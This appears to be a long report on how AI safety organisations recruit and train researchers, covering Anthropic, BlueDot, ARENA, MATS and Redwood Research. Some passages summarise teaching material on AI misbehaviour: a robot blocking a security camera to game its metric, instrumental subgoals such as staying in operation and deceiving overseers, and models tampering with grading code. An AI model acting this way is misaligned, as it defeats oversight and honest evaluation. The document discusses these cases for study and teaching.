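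Candidates also answer the stock question before they own any stock, so the interview can't show how they will feel after five years of watching their savings grow. The employees who would lose the most from a costly safety decision joined years ago, when a question about the share price was almost entirely hypothetical, if anyone asked it.

### Protecting a purpose or selecting for conformity

High pay attracts people who want high pay, so a company that has to pay well to compete for researchers needs some other way, such as screening, to keep its purpose from fading as it hires. In Harrison and Carroll's simulations of mergers, selective hiring was among the strongest influences on whether a culture survived. A safety team may also one day need its colleagues in engineering and sales to accept a delay that costs them money. Leaders would find that decision much harder to make if most of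 those colleagues had joined for the stock.

Screening may also help with candor. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has said that he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture, and that he can speak to employees without a filter because Anthropic tries to hire people it can trust. This seems plausible, since a leader who expects newcomers to leak what he says, or to treat every safety concern as bad news for the share price, will probably tell them less.

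Some evidence suggests that people hired through this process like working at Anthropic. 虎嗅网 reports that engineers are 8 times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way around, and 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the other way around. According to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Anthropic News* (2026), Amodei credits the hiring standards for keeping employees, and he mentioned two people who left and came back within two weeks, apologizing. But a rapidly rising share price would also keep people, whatever their motives. Comparing the later behavior of people who scored well in the interview with that of people who barely passed would be more informative. Anthropic could do this among its employees, but it still wouldn't know how the people it rejected would have turned out.

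Critics of the interview worry about what sort of person does well in it. An Anthropic hiring manager called it "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview" in a text message to a candidate who didn't get the job. The Post's reporters saw a screenshot of the message. The manager may well have been joking, and one text is weak evidence, but The Information also heard the word "cultish" from researchers. It named the recruiting process as one possible reason Anthropic's staff are unusually devoted.

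An employee who left in 2026 gave the Post a more substantial criticism, saying that people at Anthropic see themselves as the responsible ones and reason that "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". An interview that favors people who already admire the company would make it less likely that anyone inside questions this reasoning. It could also keep out the dissenters whom March's simulated organization needed to correct its mistakes. If 虎嗅网 is right that candidates gain credit for well-argued criticism, Anthropic's interviewers are at least trying to avoid this. Whether they succeed would depend on the interviewer, and perhaps on whether the candidate criticizes a detail of policy or the company's reasons for existing. Google DeepMind's safety team, by contrast, says it is not looking for any one type of person.

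One applicant's complaint on Blind suggests that the stock question could favor the wrong people. The applicant told the interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good and stay ethical while building a sustainable business. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," the applicant wrote. The account is anonymous and relies on the applicant's impression of the interviewer's reaction. But if interviewers do mark people down for such answers, honest candidates will do worse than those who say what the company wants to hear. If 60% of mission-driven people pass and 80% of the others do, as in the last row of the table, the company ends up with a lower share of mission-driven people than if it had picked applicants at random.

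Part of the trouble is the question's wording, since almost anyone would be unhappy to lose a fortune, including people who would vote for the decision that caused the loss. Interviewers would learn more by asking whether the candidate would support the decision and what evidence they would want first.

Candidates might also reasonably ask whether the company would go through with it. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, and that it has already given up revenue for its mission. Mills mentions two potentially costly decisions: Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, which lost it government contracts, and it limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. She adds that it isn't clear whether either decision reduced revenue overall, since the Claude app reached the top of the US app store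 charts after the dispute with the military. But Landymore notes that in 2026 the company dropped a pledge to stop training a model if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards.

### Belief, sacrifice and skill

The culture interview touches on at least two traits, neither of which is research skill. It is easy to treat them as a single trait called "mission alignment", the fit between a person's motives and an organization's purpose.

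Belief in AI risk is a view about the world, and a person can hold it sincerely and still want to get rich or be a poor researcher. Willingness to give up money is closer to a character trait, and many people who would make large sacrifices for a cause have never thought about AI. The technical rounds are meant to test research skill, though they probably measure programming and problem-solving better than research judgment. Vendrov's teammate who had come for the technology may have been very skilled without believing in AI risk.

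Anthropic also looks for qualities such as low ego, which is likewise separate from what a person thinks about AI. Boris Cherny, who leads work on the company's coding tool Claude Code, told Burleigh (2026), in *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for*, that low ego is a must because "ego just gets in the way of stuff".

Each requirement shrinks the pool. Suppose believing in AI risk, being willing to give up money for it and being skilled enough were each true of a third of applicants. If these traits were unrelated, only one applicant in 27 would have all three. The traits are probably somewhat related, so the real share may be higher. But a company that hires thousands of people a year will still have to compromise on something, and if an interviewer gives a single score for "culture", nobody may notice which trait it has compromised on.

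Even a person with all three traits may disagree with the team about the threat model or how to respond to it. Vendrov wanted AI to go well and agreed to give away most of his equity. But by his second month, he writes, Anthropic's high-level approach to alignment research "just doesn't add up for me", because he couldn't see how training helpful and harmless assistants would scale to more capable systems. A better interview might have revealed this disagreement, but it isn't obvious that Anthropic should have screened him out for it.

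If norms of conduct and beliefs about the world deserve different treatment, it seems more defensible to screen for conduct, such as whether someone would report a failed safety test even if doing so cost them money. The quandary question and the calls to former colleagues are mostly meant to test conduct. Questions about how large the risks from AI are come closer to testing belief, and a candidate with an unusual but well-founded view could fail them.

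## Courses and reading groups for new safety researchers

Many of Anthropic's early employees had read the same essays before they met, although nobody had arranged it. Courses now assign shared readings to thousands of people, so a safety team can hire someone who already knows the field's main arguments and techniques. Courses can't easily teach what a team has learned but never published. Nobody seems to have published the share of safety researchers who took a course before they were hired.

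### BlueDot Impact: facts and arguments

The largest courses grew out of a volunteer reading program. In 2021 Richard Ngo wrote a curriculum for a group in Cambridge, England. EA Cambridge's *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* reports about 150 participants and 25 facilitators for one cohort that year. The program became a permanent organization with the founding of BlueDot Impact in 2022. BlueDot has now trained more than 10,000 people, including those who took its courses on AI policy and biosecurity.

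*Technical AI Safety*, BlueDot Impact's current course for technical people, is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. In each of the six units, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others for a two-hour video call led by someone who knows the field. The units cover, in order, why safe AI is hard to build, training methods, tests for dangerous behavior, ways to look inside a model, ways to limit harm, and how to start contributing.

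Some of the material comes from the labs. In the third unit, participants choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and spend an hour on how that company tests its models. BlueDot Impact's *Training safer models* assigns research plans from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It allows 25 minutes for three readings, but DeepMind's plan alone is more than 100 pages, so participants can read only a small part of that plan.

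BlueDot's Technical AI Safety course mainly teaches facts and arguments. A software engineer who finished it wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that he now had "at least a working map" of research he hadn't looked at seriously before. Graduates who want to practice research can apply to a separate project program, where they work with an expert.

### ARENA: technical skill

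ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London that teaches people to build and examine AI models, much as the nonprofit Redwood Research did in its earlier bootcamps. The first week, on neural networks, is optional. Participants then spend a week each on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do), and the last week on a project. On most days they hear a lecture and then program in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help.

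ARENA received 571 applications for the course that ended in June 2026. Twenty-seven people started and 26 finished. The two previous cohorts had 27 and 29 participants, for a total of 82 in ten months, counting only those who finished the latest course.

Participants rated their skills out of 10 before and after the course. The average rose from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations. They guessed that learning the material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks, but only 1.3 weeks for the evaluations week. Just one person chose that week as their favorite part. Some wanted more guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one. This takes research judgment, which is harder to teach through exercises than programming an agent because there is often no answer to check against.

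ARENA shares an office with other safety groups, and participants repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field at lunch and dinner. One valued "orienting myself to what people seem to think is important". This is useful to a newcomer, but it is different from learning why people think so, or whether they are right.

### MATS and the Anthropic Fellows program: research judgment

If people learn research judgment mostly by working with others, they need an apprenticeship more than a syllabus. MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London, places each fellow with an experienced researcher for 10 to 12 weeks. A research manager also helps them choose a manageable project and keep making progress. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants since late 2021. Fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded research, and more than 80% are accepted.

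About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort, and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). Each cohort has around 100 mentors, so each mentor has only one or two fellows. That is fewer newcomers per experienced person than in a company growing at Anthropic's recent pace.

Thomas Larsen, a 2022 MATS fellow, gives an example of what a mentor can change. Before MATS, he was teaching himself a branch of mathematical alignment theory because he liked the math, and he had no view of his own about which parts of the alignment problem were important. Afterward, he writes, he could focus on the parts that mattered most. MATS chose this testimonial for its website, so it doesn't show how often the program has this effect.

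The Anthropic Fellows program is similar, but a single company runs it. Researchers at Anthropic pitch projects to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with their mentor over four months. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. The first cohort had 10 to 15 people and lasted six months, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*.

Fellows learn how researchers at Anthropic choose and carry out projects, but only on questions that fit the company's priorities. The program is also a four-month job trial, after which a mentor should know much more about a fellow's judgment and conduct than an interviewer could. More than 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic, which is about 70 people if all 200 fellows have finished. But the program no longer trains only safety researchers. USC Viterbi's *Apply today*, a notice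 for students, lists tracks for January 2027 in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine-learning systems.

### Google DeepMind's short course

Google DeepMind's safety team offers a much shorter introduction, *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*, which Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah released in February 2025. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The recorded talks and two exercises take about 75 minutes. After a brief introduction, the course covers the alignment problem in 28 minutes and the team's technical approach in 27, including amplified oversight, monitoring, interpretability and stress tests. The last 18 minutes cover governance, including tests for dangerous capabilities.

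The main threat model in Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook* is an AI system that plans deliberately toward a goal its developers didn't intend. The workbook describes a program that considers every possible plan, predicts the consequences, scores them and carries out the plan with the highest score. Such a system may adopt *instrumental subgoals*, which are steps that help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation, gaining resources or tricking the people in charge. In one example, the designers want a robot to push one box into a hole, but its metric gives a point for every box. There is a security camera as a precaution, but the robot can score more by blocking its view and then continuing to push boxes. Participants have to invent their own example, preferably one they can program.

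The course then explains where a wrong goal could come from. In *specification gaming*, the training rewards the wrong thing and the system learns to do it well. In *goal misgeneralization*, the training rewards the right thing, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards. The workbook separates both from a plain lack of skill:

| Failure | Was the training data wrong? | Does the system pursue a goal competently? |
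|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | No | Yes |
| Capability misgeneralization | No | No |

Participants apply these categories to four real cases. In one, a system had to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of lifting it. This is specification gaming. In a harder case, a language model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless explained how to break into a neighbor's house. Classifying this case requires knowing whether the model's training data had rewarded similar answers, and participants can choose "It depends" as their answer.

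Nothing public shows that DeepMind uses the course with its own staff. The announcement addressed students, researchers and professionals, and ended by inviting them to apply for jobs on the team. The workbook's slides have "Confidential - Google DeepMind" in the footer, which could mean that they started as internal training material or only that someone used a company template. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) credits the team's written plans with organizing its work internally but doesn't mention the course. The course may still help new staff, since anyone who watched it before joining would know what the team means by "amplified oversight".

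### One week in a reading group

The first week of BlueDot's course covers some of the same ideas in more depth. BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* lists six required resources, which take 1 hour and 50 minutes in total:

- *What is AI alignment?*
- *Specification Gaming: How AI Can Turn Your Wishes Against You*
- *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*
- *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*
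- *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one*
- *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*

The third is an essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She imagines a child who inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help the child, some only want the child's approval, and some have plans of their own, but all behave well in the interview. Developers could be in the child's position if they judge a model only by its behavior in training. The fourth is a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR found models that raised their scores by tampering with the grading code instead of doing the task. Four optional readings include older essays on how AI could defeat humanity and why it would try.

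The group then meets for two hours, which gives each of eight people at most 15 minutes to speak. They could discuss whether METR's models resemble the candidates who want approval or the ones with their own plans, and what evidence would distinguish the two. They could also discuss whether better grading code would stop the models from cheating or only teach them to cheat less visibly.

After this week, a newcomer should be able to recognize specification gaming in an unfamiliar case, explain why good behavior in training is weak evidence of good motives, and support the argument with a recent example. They probably couldn't design an experiment to distinguish a model that seeks approval from one with hidden plans, or judge whether the experiment would be worth six months of a team's time.

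Student groups teach similar material but assign less work. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the syllabus of an MIT group, runs for eight weeks and requires no work outside the weekly meetings. This makes it easier to keep attending, but members have less time to form an opinion before they hear everyone else's.

### What the outcome figures measure

| Program | Reported outcome | Who is in the count | Main weakness |
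|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | Graduates; no sample size given | BlueDot decides which roles count |
| ARENA, June 2026 | 6 had full-time safety jobs to go to | All 26 who finished | All six had their offers before the course began |
| MATS, 2026 | 75% work in AI alignment, transparency and security | Alumni, out of 631 participants | Many might have done so without MATS |
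| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% worked on alignment | 72 alumni, a 46% response rate | More than half didn't answer |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 65% published; over 35% joined Anthropic | More than 200 fellows | Anthropic both chooses the fellows and hires them |

BlueDot Impact's figures are the hardest to interpret. Its 2025 *Course portfolio vision* gives about 5,000 people trained and around 1,000 graduates in high-impact jobs. The current course page gives twice as many people trained but only "100s" working on making AI go well. BlueDot probably changed its definition, since hundreds of graduates are unlikely to have left the field.

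*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a 2024 survey of MATS alumni that received 72 responses. The response rate was 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. The true share working on alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents did, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS's later figures are also easy to misread. Early in 2026 it advertised that 80% of alumni worked in safety or security, but it counted only those who finished before 2025, so the fall to 75% may reflect newer alumni who haven't found a job yet.

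A larger problem is that MATS accepts about one applicant in 18, so its fellows would often have done well anyway. MATS could get a better comparison by also following the careers of the roughly 63 people it waitlisted for summer 2026, though some will probably join other programs.

Even if a program placed every participant in a job, that wouldn't show that newcomers reason like veterans, because employers also hire for programming skill, publications and recommendations. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skill (32 mentions), but alumni also mentioned a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni.

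Mentors' ratings come closer, since mentors watch fellows work for months. Mentors score domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment separately. But MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60% to 69% of the variation in scores in each of four cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows. The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. Another possible explanation is that strong researchers tend to know more about safety. Either way, we can't learn much from the ratings about who has the knowledge without the judgment.

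MATS has also tried to test judgment directly, with a research-taste test in which applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took the test in 2026. In random pairs of one applicant whom a mentor had ranked for a place and one whom no mentor had ranked, the ranked applicant would score higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 24 people caught misusing AI averaged 64.2 points, about the same as the top group's 64.4, so a good score may only reflect the use of a good chatbot.

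Applicants take this test before the program, so it can't show what MATS taught them. MATS could learn more by giving fellows a new version at the end, without AI, and giving their mentors the same version. If fellows' answers and reasons had moved closer to their mentors', that would be some evidence that the mentors had passed on their judgment, though not that their judgment was right.

### The same few arguments

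The main criticism of shared syllabuses is that newcomers learn to repeat the same few arguments without knowing where those arguments fail. They would then bring little of the variety that made newcomers useful in March's simulation.

A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. Suppose *n* people each estimate the size of a risk, their errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

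*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If people's judgments have a correlation of 0.3, twenty people give about as much evidence as three independent ones, and two hundred give only slightly more. Nobody has measured this correlation among safety researchers, so 0.3 is an illustration. But a team that hires twenty graduates of the same course and finds that they all agree should not be very reassured.

There are some signs of sameness across these programs. BlueDot, DeepMind and the MIT group all introduce the alignment problem through specification gaming. MATS found that 52% of fellows' presentations in an earlier cohort featured interpretability. Selection may add to the sameness. According to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, the program scored applicants in 2026 on how they prioritized AI risks. If higher scores meant closer agreement with MATS's own priorities,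 the program was filtering out some disagreement before teaching began.

Syllabuses can also fall behind the research. Shah and Farquhar report that, after mainly negative results, DeepMind's interpretability researchers moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into understandable parts. ARENA still taught the method in June 2026, though it had added newer ones. One participant asked whether the course should spend less time on this kind of interpretability.

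Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in *The Hubinger lectures on AGI safety* that one specific, detailed model of the problem is worth more than a survey course's shallow overview of many, because a person can use it to work out which projects would help. His course has six lectures of about two hours each. His approach is a good way to avoid shallowness, but if everyone took the same lectures, they would also share his mistakes.

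Apprenticeship could avoid both problems if different mentors taught different detailed models. MATS tries to arrange this by asking people with a range of perspectives which mentors to choose. The choice matters because the 87 prospective mentors for winter 2024–25 asked for 223 fellows in total, and MATS expected to accept 80. Even so, four of the alumni featured on MATS's website had the same mentor, Hubinger. They went on to do quite different work, which suggests that people can share a mentor without ending up with the same research agenda.

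Organizers have also revised what they teach. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* began with AGI, then covered misspecified rewards, misgeneralized goals and ways to oversee AI by breaking up tasks. The current version adds risks from many AI systems interacting and an hour on one company's safety tests. ARENA has added material on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned, and MATS now has a biosecurity track. ARENA may now put less emphasis on helping participants form their own views of different research agendas. This was one of its three goals in 2023, but it isn't among the four criteria ARENA used to judge its 2026 course.

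People who skip the courses don't necessarily think more independently than those who take them. They may know fewer arguments, or have learned the same ones from the same websites. Covering more topics doesn't guarantee more varied opinions either, since a class can still agree on all of them. MATS could check its own effect by asking fellows to rank AI risks again at the end of the program and seeing whether their answers had moved closer together.

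## Redwood Research: how a nonprofit's hiring and research judgment changed

In early 2022, Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, ran a bootcamp much like ARENA's and hired some of the attendees. Its staff grew from about six to about twenty in a year, then fell to two, and had risen to twelve by mid-2025.

The fullest account of this history comes from Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a nearly four-hour conversation recorded around mid-2025. Shlegeris helped start Redwood's safety research in 2021, and Greenblatt joined that December. Both are blunt about their own mistakes, but they were recalling events up to four years old, and the people who left weren't there to give their side.

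### A plan to double every six months

Redwood began its safety research in mid-2021 with six or seven staff and planned to double its technical staff every six months, a plan Shlegeris now calls foolish. At the time, funders had money to spend, talented people were becoming interested in AI safety, and the founders expected to become unusually good at managing large amounts of safety research.

A team that keeps doubling every six months has a median tenure of six months, even if nobody leaves. It has three newcomers for every veteran, while a team growing at Anthropic's recent pace has two. Redwood's position was even harder because its leaders were also new to this kind of research.

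| Date | Headcount | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 6 or 7 | Staff |
| January 2022 | About 12 | Technical staff, after the first doubling |
| Mid-2022 | About 20 | Includes interns, many of them part-time |
| March 2023 | 10 | Researchers, including people on work trials |
| Late 2023 | 4 | Full-time staff |
| Low point, date unclear | 2 | Shlegeris and Greenblatt |
| Mid-2025 | 12 | Full-time employees, without interns and visiting fellows |

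The March 2023 figure comes from critics of Redwood, who put its earlier peak at 15 researchers, or 20 with interns. That peak agrees with Shlegeris's memory. The other figures come from him and Greenblatt.

Many of the twenty had only temporary positions. Others left as Redwood lost interest in their projects, and Shlegeris says these departures were usually partly their choice and partly his. Around the end of 2023, the leaders also seriously considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies. Greenblatt recalls that staff who asked about job security were told their jobs were not at all secure.

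### What people learned at MLAB

The first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, or MLAB, ran for three weeks in January 2022. The organizers expected to invite about 20 people, according to Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*. Redwood later reported, in its announcement of the second MLAB, that 28 took part. Shlegeris remembers about 40 people and a December start, but he may be thinking of the second MLAB, which had about 40 places and a planned start in August 2022.

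Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, on top of lectures and reading. They rebuilt well-known AI models from scratch, starting with an image-recognition model and moving on to language models and reinforcement learning. Shlegeris wanted to recreate his experience at a coding bootcamp he attended at 19, where he could work for hours without getting stuck, because someone nearby could always help.

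Some participants were surprised by how little of the course was about alignment, which came up mainly in question sessions with researchers and in casual conversation. Shlegeris thought alignment research takes the same skills as understanding AI systems in general, so people might as well study the systems first and apply the knowledge to alignment later.

These technical skills were fairly easy to pass on. Redwood accepted teaching assistants who didn't yet know all the material if they had a month free to study it. Others could also reuse the curriculum. *Apply for the ML Winter Camp in Cambridge, UK*, by Barnard, Hardie and colleagues, advertised a January camp for beginners based on MLAB's first two weeks.

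Redwood also recruited through MLAB. It hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first course, and a fourth participant turned down an offer. About two-thirds of the 28 participants were students who couldn't start a job right away, which means Redwood made offers to roughly four of the nine or so who could. Greenblatt came to Redwood through MLAB, where he wrote course material and worked as a teaching assistant.

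Shlegeris thinks that perhaps a majority of participants now work on AI safety, though he adds that many would have done so anyway. One possible exception is a young trader who told the organizers he was very unlikely to give up his salary for safety work, but who now does it at an AI company.

### REMIX and the shortage of supervisors

In its next program, REMIX, Redwood asked newcomers to do original research. In the REMIX announcement, Redwood said it planned to bring 30 to 50 people to Berkeley around December 2022 and January 2023, for at least a month each. After a week of training, they would work on interpretability in small groups, each trying to explain how a small language model produces a particular behavior. A few would arrive early and stay about two months to advise the others.

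Redwood believed so many people could work at once because it had developed a new automated test for checking their results. The test could reject wrong explanations but couldn't confirm right ones, and Redwood planned to require it for all serious results. Until then, researchers had lacked a clear standard of evidence for such explanations, which made it hard to trust work from a large group. The test would also save senior researchers some review time.

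However, researchers could not use the test to judge whether a behavior was worth explaining. In the announcement, Shlegeris warned that researchers had so far chosen behaviors that looked easy to explain, and that these were probably exceptions. He also wrote that Redwood was running REMIX partly for the results and partly to train people and practice managing large projects.

His doubts grew during a week's break in the program, when he walked around the empty classroom where he had been lecturing and wondered whether this research deserved so much of Redwood's effort. Greenblatt recalls that they had both become much more pessimistic about it even before REMIX began, so Redwood was training dozens of people in research that its leaders were starting to abandon.

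Participants also had little supervision. If Redwood had about ten researchers at the time, as it did in March 2023, then 30 to 50 participants meant three to five per researcher, compared with one or two fellows per mentor at MATS. Redwood's critics heard that many REMIX projects failed for lack of research mentorship. Participants who had arrived a few weeks earlier could explain the software, but they were poorly placed to tell a group that its research question was bad.

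### Learning to choose projects

The leaders' own judgment was still developing. All of Redwood's technical staff spent six months on its first project, and four people then continued it. Shlegeris now says they should have assumed that their first paper would go badly and started with a project that would take about a month. That way, they would have gone through the whole process once, from choosing a question to publishing an answer, before committing most of the organization to one project.

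He also regrets how Redwood chose its next direction. He favored interpretability partly because he thought it suited his strength in mathematics, but mathematics turned out not to be the most important skill. In his view, Redwood's strength was thinking through how AI development might go and finding modest, practical measures that others might neglect. He wishes they had realized this before hiring.

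Greenblatt attributes many of the team's mistakes to "just generically not being very good researchers or something". The team had poor instincts about what to try first, how soon to build a rough version, and when to give up. He doesn't think a blog post on how to do research would have prevented these mistakes. By 2023 the team had learned to try the simplest method first and compare everything else with it, and Shlegeris credits this partly to their earlier mistakes.

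Redwood also became less candid because it wanted to grow. It initially overstated the results of its first project. After several people objected, including Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, it published an apology with a more cautious account. Shlegeris says he felt pressure to make Redwood look strong because it was competing for hires with Anthropic, whose pitch to recruits he considered dishonest. He now thinks Redwood should have kept to very high standards of accuracy, and that this would also have attracted people who cared about accuracy.

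### The 2023 criticism and the replies

In March 2023 an anonymous group calling itself Omega posted a long critique of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum. *[Linkpost] Critiques of Redwood Research* linked to it from another forum. The group had sent Redwood a draft and relied partly on confidential conversations with current and former staff.

The critics thought Redwood had achieved too little for the roughly $21 million it had received, a third of which went to running a shared office. They blamed a shortage of senior machine learning researchers for two abrupt changes of direction, each of which led to several people losing their jobs. They also complained that Redwood left much of its work unpublished or posted it only where other AI safety people would see it.

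They described more serious problems with the culture. They had heard of several people who were fired, some with little warning, after a personal problem or a conflict at work made them temporarily less productive. They also reported frequent burnout and work trials lasting up to four months.

Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, replied that its most important error had been "trying to scale up too quickly". He said this had strained inexperienced managers and contributed to some people having an unexpectedly bad experience. Karnofsky and his colleague Ajeya Cotra had warned him more than once about growing too fast. Thomas had gone ahead because he feared that waiting for a very clear research plan would slow Redwood's learning and give fewer people a chance to contribute.

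The critics were also concerned that close personal ties between Redwood and Open Philanthropy might have weakened the funder's oversight. Those warnings show that at least two people at Open Philanthropy questioned Redwood's growth, but the funder still gave Redwood a second grant of $10 million in 2022.

Thomas rejected the claim that Redwood had started its first project without knowing the earlier research. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, added that almost any ambitious project looks like an obvious mistake once it has failed. He considered Shlegeris as good as a research scientist at a top university. But even he thought that Redwood should have been able to abandon one follow-up project after one or two months instead of several, and that unfamiliarity with the literature had slowed it down.

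Thomas said much less about the dismissals. In the comments, a former employee described an awful experience at Redwood, mainly for the reasons the critics gave. Another commenter had learned from an automated email that their contract had ended early, but attributed this to a communication problem after talking to Shlegeris. A woman who worked in the shared office said she felt very comfortable there. We can't tell from these accounts how common bad treatment was, but the complaints probably had some basis, given Thomas's apology. According to the critics, Redwood was already moving toward giving people two months' notice or feedback before letting them go.

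Shlegeris later came close to agreeing with the critics about senior staff. Redwood had talked seriously about hiring Ethan Perez, who went to Anthropic, and Rohin Shah, who stayed at Google DeepMind. Shlegeris thinks a larger staff would have worked far better if either had joined. Greenblatt replies that Shlegeris is picturing Perez with the skills he has today, and that in 2022 Perez would have needed strong opinions about what Redwood should do. Redwood's later recovery came mostly from people who had been there through the mistakes. Its leaders did acquire better judgment, but other people lost their jobs in the process.

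### A smaller group

From about early 2023, Greenblatt had more influence over hiring, and he was more skeptical of a large staff than Shlegeris was. The AI control paper that set Redwood's new direction took about four months, with an average of two or three people working on it. Greenblatt thinks projects go faster when very few people own all the work, because nobody has to wait for anybody else.

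The follow-up took 16 or 17 months. People joined and left partway through, and several had little experience. The comparison isn't a clean test of team size, because the first project could use a ready-made set of programming problems, while the second team had to build much of its own test environment. Shlegeris adds that many people on the slow project have become much better researchers and now work productively at Redwood. Some of the extra time went into training them, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

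Habits that suit two people can also make it hard for a third to work with them. Greenblatt keeps his experiments in very long files of code and often runs the parts in an order he carries in his head. Shlegeris says this works because Greenblatt has an unusually large working memory, but that other people find the files hard to approach.

By mid-2025 Redwood's twelve employees were writing blog posts, supervising MATS fellows and running fairly small experiments. Redwood planned to grow somewhat over the following six months, so it may be larger now. Shlegeris was still unsure how far to expand. He had considered recruiting safety researchers from Anthropic but wasn't confident enough that they should move, and he worried that Redwood was too timid about pitching to people.

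### Conversation and public writing

Both leaders learned how to think about AI risk by reading Paul Christiano's blog archive and talking with him often, rather than from a course. Christiano, a researcher, advised Redwood in its early years. Shlegeris says the blog was a big part of how they got started, but Greenblatt thinks they learned more from talking to people.

Few newcomers can have regular conversations with someone like Christiano, and Redwood now publishes much of its own thinking. Writing seems best suited to ideas that are simple but easy to miss. For example, Shlegeris finds that many researchers don't reliably distinguish between safety methods meant to stop an AI system from developing bad goals and those meant to limit the damage if it already has them. Greenblatt says researchers don't need to learn very much background material, and he wishes the field had a textbook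 that at least explained what people disagree about. He and Shlegeris guess that only a few dozen people have this background now, though some newcomers pick it up immediately.

It is unclear how much the writing helps. Greenblatt says that Christiano considers his own blogging mostly not that useful, because readers either ignored it or would have worked out the same ideas anyway. Shlegeris is more hopeful and has considered hiring people just to write. He would want them at Redwood, though, where colleagues could discuss the ideas with them, so the writing would still depend on conversation. Writing also may not teach the judgment that Greenblatt says Redwood lacked in 2022. A reader can learn from a post that Redwood should have dropped a project sooner and still not recognize when to drop their own.

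Although Redwood has only twelve people, its leaders don't share all their reasons for the work. Shlegeris sincerely tells recruits that it reduces the risk of AI systems taking over. But his deeper motives involve unusual views about the very long-term future, and he worries that leaving them out might mislead people. Greenblatt compares this to a chair company not telling its carpenters that chairs are mostly empty space. Many of Redwood's staff don't share the more speculative views, and Greenblatt thinks they can do most of the work equally well without them.

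## Published research plans: Google DeepMind's safety team

In April 2025, Google DeepMind's main safety team published a long document that sets out much of its reasoning. The plan explains which risks the team works on, what it assumes about future AI, and which research follows from those assumptions.

### A team that nearly doubled in twenty months

The team grew out of two earlier ones, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. It grew by 39% in 2023 and another 37% by August 2024, nearly doubling in about 20 months. At that rate, a team of 30 to 50 people in August 2024 would have had about 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. Even if nobody left, nearly half the members in August 2024 had joined since the beginning of 2023.

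At that time the team had two parts. AGI Alignment worked on interpretability and amplified oversight, among other things. Frontier Safety tested models for dangerous abilities and led work on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for handling those abilities. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar were describing seven areas of work. The team doesn't seem to have published a headcount since 2024.

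Rohin Shah, who leads the team, wrote in early 2025 that people were by far its scarcest resource. He guessed that increasing staff by up to 25% would help about ten times as much as increasing computing power by the same percentage. He warned that above 25%, a team could grow so quickly that adding another person would make it worse off. His team had grown by more than 25% in 2023 and again in the first eight months of 2024.

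In August 2024, the biggest bets of Google DeepMind's safety team were amplified oversight, frontier safety and interpretability, but the team admitted that these didn't necessarily add up to a systematic way of reducing risk. It gave this, rather than growth, as its reason for writing a plan that would map the whole problem and show what was missing. By early 2025 it was already using an internal draft to plan its research.

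### Four kinds of risk and five assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the team's research plan. It has thirty authors, one of whom had already left the company. It sorts severe risks into four areas and addresses two of them.

| Risk area | What happens | Example | Does the team take it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
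| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm | A hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure | Yes |
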